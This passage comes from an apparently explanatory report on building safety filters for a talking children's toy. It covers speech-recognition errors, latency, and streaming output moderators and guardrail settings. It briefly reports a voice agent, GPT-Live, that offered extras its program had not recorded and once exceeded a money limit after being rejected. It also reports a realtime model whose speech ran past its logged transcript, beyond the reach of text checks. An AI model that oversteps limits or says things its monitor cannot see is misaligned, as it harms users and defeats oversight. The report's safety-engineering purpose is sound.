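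A builder can't get *a* by subtracting the word error rate from 100%, because errors tend to cluster in particular requests. In Alsayegh and Masood's test, 43% of the transcripts of moderately impaired speech were perfect. If only perfect transcripts counted as good, *a* would be 0.43, and overall detection would be about 56% with the same *r1* and *r2*. Those figures are probably too low, because many flawed transcripts still contain the word that matters. The best way to find *a* is to record people speaking unsafe requests and check the transcripts. Recordings of everyday sentences aren't a good substitute, because slang and drug names may be harder to recognise.

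Recognition errors also cause false alarms. If a child asks "Where's my gum?" and the recogniser transcribes it as "Where's my gun?", the toy may refuse to answer and send the parents an alert. Suppose a child makes 200 harmless requests a day, and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of those with good transcripts and 5% of those with bad ones. If 80% of the transcripts are good, the filter will block 3.6 harmless requests a day, compared with 2 if all were good.

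### Waiting for the transcript

In a chained pipeline, the transcript is always ready before the reply, because the language model takes it as input. But in OpenAI's Realtime API, which developers use to connect to its speech-to-speech models, transcription starts only when the user's turn ends, and the model doesn't wait for it, according to OpenAI's *Realtime* reference page. The toy may already be answering "Where are the matches?" before the filter reads the question.

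The remedy is to make the model wait. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* recommends the following settings for developers who want to moderate the user's words:

1. The builder leaves turn detection on but sets `create_response` and `interrupt_response` to false. The server still detects when the child stops speaking, but it doesn't start a reply.
2. When the child stops, the server adds the recording to the conversation and starts transcribing it.
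3. The builder's program waits for the finished transcript.
4. The filter checks the transcript.
5. If the transcript passes, the program sends `response.create`, and the model replies. If it fails, the program plays a prepared sentence.

After a failed check, the program should also delete the recording from the conversation, or the model may use it in a later reply.

Waiting for the transcript to be produced and checked delays every reply. If transcription takes 400 milliseconds and the check takes 100, the model starts half a second later. In OpenAI's example settings, a turn ends after half a second of silence, so the model would start a full second after the user stops speaking. This uses up much of the latency budget, the time allowed between the end of the user's speech and the start of the reply.

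A builder can save time by using a recogniser that transcribes while the child is still talking, but this is usually less accurate than transcribing the finished recording, according to *Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (2026). Choosing a more efficient model can also save time. In the test by Saini and colleagues, the most efficient recognisers processed audio 10 to 100 times faster than the most accurate ones, with competitive error rates.

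The settings leave some problems for the builder to solve. Transcription can fail, in which case the server sends a separate error message, or it can take too long. The program needs a time limit, after which it asks the child to repeat the question instead of letting the model answer. With `interrupt_response` off, the child can't stop a reply by talking over it unless the builder adds code for this. The API also has an optional idle timeout that makes the model speak after a long silence. OpenAI warns that the model may then respond to speech that the turn detector missed, so a builder should leave this option off or test whether it bypasses the check.

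Ready-made software can handle most of these steps. LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* describes a program that sits between the device and OpenAI, turns off automatic replies and checks each transcript against a list of blocked phrases. Its example list includes "system update", to stop people from giving the model false instructions. An adult who asks a smart speaker whether it needs a system update would get a refusal. The example refusal also reads the blocked phrase aloud, which is a bad idea in a toy whose list contains sexual words.

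A setup mistake can be worse. If a developer selects a filter that doesn't support this kind of check, LiteLLM logs an error and starts without the filter. The toy will seem to work normally, so the developer should test it with a spoken blocked phrase after every settings change.

Waiting ensures that the check comes before the reply, but the transcript remains only a "rough guide" to what the user said.

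### Reducing the damage

A recogniser trained on children's speech is the most obvious improvement for a toy. After the 2026 contest, its organiser released an open model based on the winning entries. DrivenData's *On Top of Pasketti* gives the model's word error rate as 31% for ages three to four, 11% for ages five to seven and 10% for ages eight to eleven. Training such a model is fairly cheap, since Flasterstein and colleagues estimate that the best contest entries cost $50–250 in computing. But even the winning entries got about half the words wrong in noisy classrooms, and a filter will still fail fairly often on a three-year-old's speech.

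Using a separate speech recognition model for each age group improves accuracy only slightly. In Li's study, it reduced the overall word error rate from 12.5% to 12.3%, so a single model for all children is enough for most toys.

Another approach is to check several possible transcripts. One contest entry, which transcribed speech sounds rather than words, combined 11 models. The best single model had an error rate of 29%, and a program that chose among the candidates reduced this to 26%. Always choosing the best candidate would have lowered it to 17%, so a better transcript was often available but the program couldn't reliably identify it.

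A filter can react if any likely transcript is unsafe, without having to pick the right one, so it would flag "matches" even if the recogniser ranked "patches" higher. If two recognisers each miss the important word 20% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, both will miss it only 4% of the time. In practice, the same slurred word or barking dog will often cause errors in both, so the gain will be smaller. A method that needs less computation compares the transcript with a list of sensitive words and looks for near matches in spelling or sound. *Voice-Controlled Scratch* describes such methods for recovering misheard commands.

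Both methods increase false alarms because "gum" will always look suspicious, so when a match is doubtful, the device should ask a question instead of refusing. For example, "Do you want to play the matching game?" would clear up the question about cards without mentioning fire.

Asking the user to repeat works best when the problem was a passing noise, and helps less when the recogniser struggles with the person's voice. Common Sense Media's testers had to repeat themselves several times to some AI toys and found it frustrating, and a small child may give up. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends a retry before the system calls in a person, with an on-screen prompt as another fallback. A screenless device can't show the prompt, so after one failed retry it should give a safe stock answer or, if the words might describe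 an emergency, contact a caregiver. If one candidate transcript suggests self-harm, the device should give a prepared, kind reply instead of asking for a repeat, because that reply does little harm if the child only wanted a hug.

Finally, a builder can rely more on checking the reply. In a chained pipeline, the reply's text comes straight from the language model, so that check doesn't depend on a recogniser. Suppose 100 requests would each draw a harmful reply, the input check catches 78, and a check of the replies catches 90% of the rest. About two harmful replies get through. The input check alone would let through 22, and the reply check alone would let through 10. The real figure for both checks together would probably be higher than two, because a request subtle enough to pass one check is more likely to pass the other.

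For a toy, it makes sense to put most of the effort into checking the reply, since that is what the child hears. But the reply check will miss a disclosure if the model answers it blandly. If a child says that someone is hurting her and the toy answers "Let's sing a song!", the reply contains nothing to block. The input check should therefore concentrate on such disclosures and accept more false alarms for them than for questions about matches or gum.

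## Checking the reply before it is heard

Checking a reply before the child hears it makes the child wait a moment longer. A talking device has some delay even without a filter, so a builder should start by adding up that delay.

### The delay without a filter

Three studies timed the stages of a chained pipeline. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) played the same recorded lines to three voice agents and timed the answers at the listener's end. Two of the agents were chained pipelines built with the software kits Pipecat and LiveKit. In *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed a pipeline they had built at Salesforce. *Voice-Light* (Braun, 2026) reports on a system that one person tried in 36 exchanges. The last column of the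 table is a suggested latency budget for the plush toy. The other figures are medians unless marked otherwise.

| Step | Popoca Moran and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues | Braun | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding that the user has finished | 578 ms (LiveKit, usual case) | 700 ms (a setting) | 502 ms | 550 ms |
| Recognition | 231–237 ms | 337–509 ms | – | 0 ms extra |
| First words from the model | 680–687 ms | 296–457 ms | 336 ms | 450 ms |
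| Enough text to start the synthesiser | – | 143 ms | – | 150 ms |
| First audio from the synthesiser | – | 219–316 ms | 444 ms | 300 ms |
| Network | 188–637 ms | – | 95 ms (one way) | 200 ms |
| Total | | | | 1,650 ms |

Speech recognition need not add any delay, because the recogniser can work while the device waits to see whether the child has finished. In the tests by Popoca Moran and colleagues, it finished before the end-of-turn detector in more than 99% of responses. A recogniser that starts only after the child stops adds much more delay. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) ran Whisper and then a mid-sized language model on a fast server chip, and the first piece of text took more than about 800 ms in one request in ten.

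Adding up medians from different systems gives only a rough total, but complete measurements are in the same range. The median wait was 1.8 seconds for Pipecat agents and 2.1 seconds for LiveKit agents when they didn't have to consult another program. ChatGPT's voice mode took 1.4 seconds on average in March 2026, according to *TASTE2* (2026), and 2.2 seconds after a minute-long question.

Developers often quote delays that leave out part of the wait. Qiu and colleagues report 755 ms to the first audio, which is the total time for the model, sentence detection and synthesis. Their system also waits for 700 ms of silence before it starts, so a user would wait nearly 1.5 seconds even with instant recognition and no network delay. The self-reported delays for Pipecat and LiveKit were 9% and 22% shorter, respectively, than those the listener experienced. A toy maker should time the delay with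 a microphone next to the toy.

Some replies take much longer than the median. In 31% of responses, LiveKit's detector wrongly predicted that the speaker would continue and waited 2.5 seconds. This could happen often with small children, who pause in the middle of sentences. The wait also grew by about a second when an agent called another program, for example to check a price. A toy that fetches a passage from an approved encyclopedia might have a similar delay.

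A server that shuts down when nobody is using it adds a much longer delay. Braun's system took 32–55 seconds to start. A filter on such a server would be unavailable for the first question of the day, so the builder has to keep the server running or make the toy wait for it to start.

### How long people will wait

In conversation, the most common gap between speakers is between 0 and 200 ms, according to a study of ten languages by Stivers and colleagues (2009) that Popoca Moran and colleagues cite. People can answer this quickly because they plan their reply while the other person is still talking. The plush toy's gap of 1,650 ms is at least eight times as long, even before a filter adds any delay.

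People seem to accept longer delays from machines than from other people. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), on voice agents in healthcare, cites research in which delays under one second felt fluid and longer ones began to feel disruptive. It allows 150–300 ms for recognising speech and detecting when it ends, 500 ms for the model and 100–200 ms for synthesis. To stay within one second, the network and a filter together can take at most 250 ms.

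A study of animated characters by Maslych and colleagues (2025) found that the experience got worse once delays passed four seconds. All three phone agents had median waits under four seconds, but more than 5% of their responses took longer.

None of this research was about five-year-olds, who may give up sooner or start talking again. A sensible target for a toy is a typical wait of about two seconds, with very few waits longer than four. A two-second wait leaves roughly a third of a second for the filter.

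### Calculating the hold-back

A language model writes its reply a little at a time, so the filter can start before the reply is complete. Suppose the model writes *g* characters a second, the program sends the text to the filter every *c* characters, and each check takes *d* seconds. The first piece is complete after *c/g* seconds, and the verdict arrives *d* seconds later. Counting from the model's first character, playback of the first piece must therefore wait:

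hold-back = c/g + d

With *g* = 45, *c* = 20 and *d* = 0.3, the first piece takes 0.44 seconds to write and 0.3 seconds to check, so the hold-back is about 0.74 seconds.

According to the formula, doubling the model's speed or halving the size of the piece saves 0.22 seconds, and halving the time for the check saves 0.15. The speed in the example is modest. Qiu and colleagues measured 17.5 tokens a second from a model on their own server, which is around 70 characters a second, since a token is a word or part of a word and has about four characters in English.

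The filter adds less than the full 0.74 seconds to the budget, because the budget already includes 150 ms for the synthesiser to receive the text it needs to start. If the toy waits for the first 20 characters, then for the check, and then for the synthesiser, the total rises from 1.65 to 2.24 seconds.

A builder can remove half of the added delay by synthesising each piece while the filter checks it. The server holds the finished audio until the check is done and deletes it if the piece fails. In this example, the check and the synthesis each take 0.3 seconds, so running them at the same time reduces the total delay to 1.94 seconds. The only drawback is that the server wastes some synthesis when the filter blocks a piece.

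The server can check the child's words during the same wait. The model starts writing as soon as it has the transcript, and the server releases the first piece only if both the question and the reply pass. In a chained pipeline, checking the question adds no delay as long as it finishes before the reply check does.

### Why later pieces are easier

Speech is slow. A synthesiser speaks about 15 characters a second, so 20 characters take 1.33 seconds to say but only 0.44 seconds to write. While the toy speaks the first piece, the model and the filter can get ahead:

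| Piece | Written | Checked | Playback starts | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 s | 0.74 s | 0.74 s | 0 s |
| 2 | 0.89 s | 1.19 s | 2.08 s | 0.89 s |
| 3 | 1.33 s | 1.63 s | 3.41 s | 1.78 s |
| 4 | 1.78 s | 2.08 s | 4.74 s | 2.67 s |

If *p* is the speed of speech in characters a second, the spare time for piece number *n* is:

spare time = (n − 1) × c × (1/p − 1/g)

The child therefore waits for the filter only once per reply. Checking the second piece could take almost 1.2 seconds without causing a pause, so a builder can use a small, fast filter for the opening and add a larger, slower one to check the rest more carefully.

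This works only if the model writes faster than the toy speaks. A model that wrote 10 characters a second would need 2 seconds for each piece, and the toy would fall silent for two-thirds of a second after each one. An overloaded server can cause the same pauses.

### How much to check at a time

Small pieces shorten the wait, but they give the filter little to judge. Suppose a child asks a toy where the matches are, and the model writes "You could look in the kitchen drawer." If the filter checks 20 characters at a time, the first piece is "You could look in th", which is harmless. The filter releases it and then blocks the second piece, so the child hears the toy stop in the middle of a word.

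Waiting for the whole sentence avoids this. The sentence has 37 characters, so the wait is 1.12 seconds, 0.38 seconds longer than with 20-character pieces. A 90-character sentence would need 2.3 seconds. The builder can keep the wait short by instructing the model to open with a short sentence, and can set a maximum length after which the program sends the text to the filter even if the sentence is unfinished.

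Whatever the size of the piece being checked, the filter should also get the child's question and the reply so far, because a piece that is safe in one context may be unsafe in another. For example, "In the kitchen drawer" is a fine answer if the child asked where the spoons are, but not if the child asked where the matches are.

### When to release the reply

A builder can choose among three rules for releasing a reply. For a reply of 300 characters, which takes 20 seconds to say, they compare as follows at the speeds in the example:

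| Rule | Hold-back | What the child may hear before a block |
|---|---|---|
| Check the whole reply, then play it | 7.0 s | Nothing |
| Play each piece once it has passed | 0.74 s | Earlier pieces that passed |
| Play at once and check in parallel | None | Unsafe words, until the verdict arrives |

Checking the whole reply is the safest rule because the filter has the full context. A seven-second hold-back is too long for a conversation, but a toy for small children should give short answers anyway. A 60-character reply takes four seconds to say and needs a hold-back of 1.6 seconds. With a model that writes 150 characters a second, the toy could check a 180-character reply with a hold-back of 1.5 seconds. A faster model can therefore make a toy safer, even if its answers are no better, because the toy can check longer replies in full without a long delay.

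Two widely available toolkits check the whole reply by default. In one of them, OpenAI Guardrails, all checks finish before the user sees anything. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* recommends this for "high-assurance" uses. Setting `stream=True` instead sends the reply immediately and runs the output checks in parallel. The page warns that rule-breaking content "may briefly appear" and recommends the setting only where the risk is low and speed matters. A toy should not use this setting, because it can't take back what it has said.

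NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from the chip company NVIDIA, can also check a reply in pieces. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* gives an example with these settings:

- `chunk_size: 200` runs a check whenever 200 new tokens have arrived.
- `context_size: 50` includes the last 50 tokens of the earlier text, so that the filter can catch a problem that spans two pieces.
- `stream_first: True` sends the tokens to the user immediately, before the check.

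NVIDIA warns that with the last setting on, the user may already have received objectionable text by the time the filter blocks it, and that the developer's program has to handle such cases.

These settings suit long answers on a screen. At the speed in the example, 200 tokens, or about 800 characters, would take 18 seconds to write, while the sentence about the kitchen drawer takes two and a half seconds to say. Most of a toy's replies would be shorter than the first piece, so the check could not run before the reply ended. The 128 tokens NVIDIA suggests for a faster response would still take 11 seconds to write. A toy needs pieces of about one sentence, with `stream_first` off.

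Parallel checking is safer when the pieces are small. With 20-character pieces, the first verdict arrives after 0.74 seconds, when the toy has spoken at most 11 characters. Each later verdict arrives before the toy reaches that piece. Almost all of the risk is therefore in the opening words, and holding back the first piece until it has been checked removes that risk. OpenAI's toolkit for voice agents checks every 100 characters by default, which the model would take 2.2 seconds to write in this example.

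### Checking every token

Filters such as Llama Guard judge a complete text. A developer can run one on a reply as it is generated, but the filter rereads the whole text each time, so the work increases quickly with the reply's length. Developers train other filters, called streaming moderators, to judge unfinished text.

Qwen3Guard-Stream, from Alibaba, classifies the reply's safety after every token. It is a language model with two small classifiers attached to its last layer, one for the user's message and one for the reply so far. Each estimates how likely the text is to be safe, unsafe or "controversial", a label for content that some policies allow and others don't. The model stores its processing of earlier tokens, so each new token takes little extra work.

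To train such a filter, developers need to know at which token a reply becomes unsafe. Marking this by hand in thousands of replies would take too long, so, as the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains, the developers automated it:

1. They cut an unsafe reply off after a given token and had several language models finish it in different ways.
2. A filter for complete texts judged the results. If at least 85% were unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate.
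3. A large language model then judged the cut-off text by itself, without guessing how it would continue.
4. The first token that met both conditions marked the start of the unsafe part, and everything after it counted as unsafe too.

Step 3 matters because models sometimes continue a harmless opening in a harmful way. Without this step, the filter might learn to block openings such as "First, you".

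Single tokens can cause false alarms, so the filter blocks a reply only after two unsafe verdicts in a row. Waiting for one more token takes less than a tenth of a second in the example. But if a reply becomes unsafe only at its last token, no second verdict follows, so a builder should have the filter block the reply after one unsafe verdict there.

To test the timing, people marked the first unsafe sentence in each of 813 unsafe replies. The filter raised its first alarm within that sentence in about 86% of the replies. Judging unfinished text made the filter slightly less accurate overall. On English replies, the largest version had an average F1 score of 81.1 out of 100, compared with 83.9 for the version that reads the whole reply. The F1 score combines the share of unsafe replies caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

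The difference can be larger in other languages. For the smallest version, the average score on replies in a range of languages fell from 74.2 to 70.6. A company that sells its toy in several countries should therefore test the filter in each language.

### Checking every sentence

In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable verdicts, while a verdict on the whole reply comes too late. Their system holds each sentence in a buffer and checks it once it is complete, while the model writes the next one. The user receives only sentences that have passed.

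The filter's training data consisted of 62,000 complete and partial conversations. The partial ones stop at the end of a sentence, and many of those with unsafe replies stop close to where the harm begins. On one test set, a version trained only on complete conversations caught 54% of unsafe replies by the end of the first sentence. Adding the partial conversations raised this to 83%.

Across five test sets, SentGuard caught an average of 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences. It also wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe replies at some point. On the same tests, Qwen3Guard-Stream caught about 70% of unsafe replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged about 9% of safe ones.

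Catching an unsafe reply within two sentences may be too late for a talking toy, because the child could already have heard an unsafe first sentence. SentGuard catches an average of about 80% of unsafe replies at the first sentence. This figure may be somewhat low for a toy, because one of the test sets includes the model's written reasoning, which a toy wouldn't read aloud, and the filter caught only 55% there. Some replies also become unsafe only later, so passing their harmless first sentence isn't an error. A builder needs to know what share of unsafe sentences the filter catches before they are spoken, but the published results don't include this.

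The false alarms would also be a nuisance. If the plush toy gave 200 replies a day, it would cut off about 15 harmless ones. The real number would probably be lower, because some of the test sets contain safe replies that resemble unsafe ones, and most of what a toy says is about harmless subjects such as animals.

Each check took 36 ms on average. Yu and colleagues used recorded replies to simulate the delay for an average reply of 16 short pieces. Pausing the model for each check would add 576 ms in total. At most model speeds, letting it write the next piece during the check added only 36 ms. With a check this fast, the hold-back for the kitchen-drawer sentence would fall from 1.12 to 0.86 seconds, plus any network delay between the model and the filter.

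Sentence-by-sentence checking works well in a chained pipeline, because synthesisers sound more natural when they get whole sentences and the program often has to collect them anyway. It suits speech-to-speech models less well. Yu and colleagues, who tested only text, note that sound has no explicit sentence boundaries.

### Forecasting where a reply is heading

StreamGuard estimates how harmful the rest of the reply is likely to be. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "To build a bomb, first you must". These words contain no instructions yet, so a filter that looks for the start of unsafe content may let them pass. StreamGuard should give them a high score, because most ways of finishing the sentence are harmful.

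For training, four language models each wrote four continuations of an unfinished reply. Another filter, the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream model's counterpart for complete texts, scored all 16 results from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). The average became the score that StreamGuard had to learn to predict:

risk = (score 1 + score 2 + … + score 16) / 16

For example, if 12 of the 16 continuations are harmful and score 1, and the others score 0, the risk is 0.75. By default, StreamGuard counts anything above 0.5 as unsafe and, like Qwen3Guard-Stream, blocks after two unsafe verdicts in a row. It needs the continuations only for training. In use, the filter makes a single estimate, which took 2.4 to 9.5 ms in the tests.

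Kavumba and colleagues used the same 813 unsafe replies as the developers of Qwen3Guard. They counted an alarm as on time if it came by the end of the first unsafe sentence. The last column shows how often each filter flagged harmless replies that resemble unsafe ones.

| Filter | On time | Late | Never | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, 8B | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
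| StreamGuard, 1B (based on Gemma) | 92.3% | 4.2% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| StreamGuard, 0.3B (based on Gemma) | 91.3% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 11.6% |

The sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The 1B version has the lowest miss rate, 3.5%, but this counts only the replies that the filter never flagged. If a toy releases one sentence at a time, the child has already heard the unsafe sentence by the time a late alarm comes. Adding late alarms to the misses raises the 1B version's rate to 7.7%, slightly more than the 8B version's 7.4%. The rate could be higher still for a toy that releases smaller pieces, because an alarm at the end of the sentence counts as on time even if most of the sentence has already played.

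Builders can make the forecast more cautious by training the model on the highest of the 16 scores instead of the average. When Kavumba and colleagues did this with the 8B version, it raised 95.1% of alarms on time, but false alarms rose from 4.5% to 6.8% and accuracy on ordinary test sets fell. The extra false alarms may be worth it for a toy that can fall back on a friendly prepared sentence.

Forecasting whether a reply will become harmful suits speech because the device can stop a sentence before the harmful part. But it can also block a reply that would have been harmless. A sentence in a story might begin "The boy found a box of matches and" and end "gave them to his mother." If the device checks whole sentences before speaking them, the filter can read to the end before deciding, so the forecast matters less.

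The published results don't show whether SentGuard or StreamGuard is better. Both beat Qwen3Guard-Stream, but in different tests. StreamGuard was also trained on scores from a Qwen3Guard model, so it may make some of the same mistakes.

For the plush toy, the best choice is probably to release whole sentences and use whichever filter makes the fewest mistakes on the toy's own replies. All three filters are fast enough that checking the first sentence will usually take less time than writing it.

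### What these tests leave out

In 91% of the 813 test replies, the first sentence is already unsafe. The test therefore provides little evidence about replies that start safely and become unsafe later, such as a bedtime story that slowly becomes frightening. It also doesn't measure how the filters handle a long conversation in which each reply adds a small piece of dangerous information.

The test sets consist mainly of written exchanges with general-purpose chatbots, and their labels follow general rules about topics such as crime, violence and sexual content. Under those rules, it is safe to tell someone that the matches are in the kitchen drawer, so a filter could score 100% on every test and still let a toy say this to a five-year-old. It could also let a toy make a child feel guilty about leaving. To catch such replies, a builder has to write rules for the child's age and train or instruct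 the filter to follow them.

None of the three studies played the replies through a loudspeaker. A text filter can't detect whether the synthesiser will read a line in a menacing voice or mispronounce a harmless word so that it sounds like a rude one. The tests also don't include the time a verdict takes to reach the toy and stop the sound. If the toy has already received two seconds of audio, blocking the reply on the server won't stop that audio from playing unless the toy can empty its buffer. Having the server send only audio that has passed the filter is safer.

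SentGuard also uses the punctuation in written text to find the ends of sentences. The text in a chained pipeline has punctuation too, but a model playing a toy character might write phrases like "Ooh ooh ooh let's go" for a long time without a full stop. The maximum length for a piece solves this by limiting how much text can build up before a check.

### Using the silence at the end of the question

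A device can gain time by drafting a reply before it is sure that the child has finished speaking. Braun's system starts drafting after as little as 160 ms of silence, while the final decision that the user has finished takes about half a second. It withholds both the text and the audio until then. If the user keeps talking and the words of the transcript change, the system discards the draft, but it keeps it if only punctuation or capitalization changes.

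Braun has detailed records of 13 exchanges. In the nine where the system could use its draft, the median delay before the server sent audio was 667 ms, compared with 1,513 ms in the other four. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because drafts are more likely to be usable when the question is short and clear.

The system doesn't include a safety filter, but its private drafts are well suited to one. The filter could check a draft's first sentence during the silence, so that an approved reply is ready when the device determines that the child has finished speaking. The child would then hear a checked reply about as soon as an unchecked one. The drawback is the work spent on drafts that nobody hears, which would be common with a child who pauses often.

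### Fillers and approved openings

A device can also make the wait feel shorter with a filler such as "Hmm, let me think." The toy can store a recording that a person has approved in advance and play it as soon as the child's turn ends. In the example budget, the filler would start after 0.55 seconds and last about 1.2 seconds. The checked reply would follow at 1.94 seconds, after a natural pause of 0.2 seconds. Even if the toy checked the whole first sentence about the kitchen drawer, the pause would be under 0.6 seconds.

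Popoca Moran and colleagues cite several studies in which fillers made a delay feel shorter. In one, fillers also made animated characters in virtual reality seem more natural, but those fillers combined speech with gestures, which most plush toys can't make. None of the studies they describe tested children.

The device should not let the model improvise its fillers. The third agent in the phone tests was GPT-Live, OpenAI's full-duplex model, which can talk while it waits for another program. Its first sound came about half a second earlier than Pipecat's, partly thanks to phrases such as "let me check". But in 65% of the cases where it needed a price or another term approved, it started speaking before the result arrived. In 61 of 77 calls, it offered the trucking company it was negotiating with at least one extra that the program hadn't recorded, compared with 16 calls for Pipecat and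 20 for LiveKit. It also once offered more money than the limit allowed, after the program had rejected its earlier attempts. A toy that talks freely while its filter is working could make similar mistakes.

Even an approved filler can go wrong:

- The toy may interrupt. If a child pauses after "Where are the matches" and the toy says "Hmm, let me think", she may never add "with the ducks on?"
- The tone may be wrong. "Ooh, good question!" is a terrible response to a child who has just said that someone hurts her.
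- The filler may slow the toy down. If the reply is ready after half a second, the child still has to listen to the end of "Hmm, let me think."
- Children may get tired of it, especially if the toy has only two or three fillers and uses one every time.

The toy can avoid the third problem, and reduce the fourth, by playing a filler only when the reply isn't ready after about a second.

An approved opening is similar, but it forms part of the reply. The builder gives the model a list of short first sentences to choose from, and the program checks that the model's choice is on the list, which takes almost no time. While the toy says "Let's think about ducks!", the filter has more than a second to check what comes next.

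The opening of a spoken reply has to make sense even if the filter blocks everything after it. Suppose a child asks whether he can jump from the roof, and the model writes "Great idea! But only jump in a story." If the filter blocks the second sentence because it mentions jumping, the child hears only "Great idea!" Openings should therefore contain no praise, agreement or promises.

The join between the opening and the rest can be audible too. Braun found that the synthesiser needed the next words before it could finish the current ones. If the opening and the reply shared one recording session, the synthesiser could hold back the last words of the opening until the rest of the text arrived. Treating them as separate utterances fixed this but sometimes left a small break in the sound. A short break is acceptable if it allows time to check the reply.

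## Filtering speech-to-speech models

In a chained pipeline, the synthesiser can only read out the text it receives, so once a filter has approved "Let's find the duck cards!", the child will hear those words. A speech-to-speech model produces audio and a transcript side by side, so approving the transcript doesn't guarantee what the child will hear. Unless the program holds the audio back, the child will also have heard at least part of the reply by the time it is complete.

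Speech-to-speech replies are also harder to edit. A chained program can delete one bad sentence and send the rest to the synthesiser, but removing a sentence from finished audio requires cutting the recording exactly between words. GPT-Live, OpenAI's full-duplex model, sends its transcript in fragments with start and end times. According to OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions*, these times are approximate and don't mark word boundaries, so a cut based on them could leave part of a deleted word in the reply.

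Builders can partly make up for the missing text stage by checking the transcript as it arrives, running a classifier on the audio, or relying on the model's own safety training.

### Checking the transcript as it arrives

OpenAI's software kit for voice agents lets developers write guardrails, small programs that check the text of what the agent is saying and can stop it. OpenAI's example stops any reply that contains "Dom", so it would also stop a toy from saying "Dominoes are fun!" A developer can replace this simple search with a classifier or a language model.

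The guardrails run in parallel with the reply, so the toy doesn't wait for them. By default, they run each time another 100 characters of transcript arrive, and again when the transcript is complete. If one finds a problem, the kit cuts off the response and sends the developer's program a `guardrail_tripped` event identifying the message.

The hold-back formula from the previous section shows when the first verdict arrives. If the transcript grows by 45 characters a second and each check takes 0.3 seconds:

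first verdict = 100/45 + 0.3 ≈ 2.5 seconds

If the toy starts playing the reply at once, at 15 characters a second, the child will have heard about 38 characters by the time the toy stops. The sentence "You could look in the kitchen drawer." has 37 characters, so if a longer reply opens with it, the child will hear the whole sentence just before the toy stops.

The result is better if the sentence is the whole reply. The transcript is then complete after 0.8 seconds, the final check runs immediately, and the verdict arrives after 1.1 seconds. By then, the toy has only said "You could look in". Instructing the model to give very short answers therefore makes this guardrail more effective, even without any other change.

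Later checks finish well before the toy speaks the text they cover. The second verdict comes after 4.7 seconds, when the toy has spoken about 71 characters, so it can stop anything unsafe between the 101st and 200th characters before the child hears it. OpenAI says the guardrail can "often" act before the user hears unsafe output, but here it acts too late for the opening of the reply.

Developers can change how often the guardrails run with a setting called `debounceTextLength`. For a reply of 300 characters, the results would be:

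| Setting | First verdict | Characters heard by then |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.7 s | 11 |
| 100 (default) | 2.5 s | 38 |
| −1 (only at the end) | 7.0 s | About 105 |

OpenAI's example of a custom setting is 500, which for most of a toy's replies would be the same as checking only at the end. A setting of 20 is much safer but requires five times as many checks as the default, which could be expensive if each check calls a language model.

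No setting makes the toy wait for a safety check before it starts talking, so the developer has to hold back the audio. This is fairly simple with a WebSocket connection, where the developer's own program controls playback. If the program holds the audio for the first 20 characters until they pass the check, the child waits 0.7 seconds longer and hears nothing unchecked.

The speed of 45 characters a second is an assumption. A builder should log when each piece of transcript arrives and when the matching audio plays, because a transcript that lags behind the audio would make all these figures worse.

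### Speech that is missing from the transcript

Checking the transcript works only if it contains what the model said. In *Bug Report*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes a case where it didn't. The developer was running a study in which people talked to a shopping assistant about protection plans for their devices. The assistant used OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 model through Microsoft's Azure service.

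In an exchange logged on 1 June 2026, a participant said they lived in Germany. The assistant correctly listed six plans, then offered to help cancel a subscription and gave an expiry date that nobody had mentioned. The transcript ended with "I", the first word of the new sentence, but the voice went on for several more seconds. The developer's program received no warning or error.

The developer saw this two or three times in about two weeks of testing. The post is one person's account of one set-up and doesn't give the number of conversations, so it can't show how common the problem is. The developer asked OpenAI whether this was known behaviour, whether any signal could reveal it and how to recover the missing speech. No answer from OpenAI appears with the post.

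Even a rare mismatch is serious for a filter. A perfect text classifier would have approved the shopping assistant's transcript, which contained only a list of plans and the word "I". If the same thing happened with the plush toy, the parents' log would also show a harmless, unfinished sentence. The only evidence of what the toy said would be the child's account, which the log would seem to contradict.

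A program can look for such mismatches by comparing the length of the audio with the length of the text. The logged part of the assistant's reply has about 150 characters, which would take 10 seconds to say at the usual speed. The full reply has about 255 and would take 17 seconds. If the program delays playback, it can block sound that runs more than, say, two seconds past the time the transcript should take. Songs, laughter and long pauses would cause false alarms, so a toy that sings needs a higher limit.

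A more thorough method is to run a separate speech recogniser on the model's audio and check that transcript instead. Recognisers make far fewer errors with a clear artificial voice than with a child's. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) created thousands of artificial spoken dialogues to test safety filters. The large version of Whisper got 1.5% of the words wrong in safe turns and 2.0% in unsafe ones, while the smaller "base" version got 3.0% and 5.3% wrong. The recogniser adds a delay, and it can only start on a piece of speech once the model has generated it.

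The best way to protect the logs is to keep the audio. OpenAI's kit can store audio in its conversation record, but doesn't by default. According to OpenAI, developers using GPT-Live can choose to store a session and download it within 30 days. The recording has the user's voice in the left channel and the model's in the right. After downloading it, a toy company could keep only the right channel, which would preserve what the toy said without keeping the child's voice any longer than necessary.

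Interrupted replies are another gap in the logs, because OpenAI's kit doesn't keep a final transcript of them.

### Classifiers that listen

Even an accurate transcript misses some problems. During one test, GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, shouted "No!" and continued in a voice like the tester's. A plush toy that suddenly spoke in a child's own voice would be frightening whatever it said.

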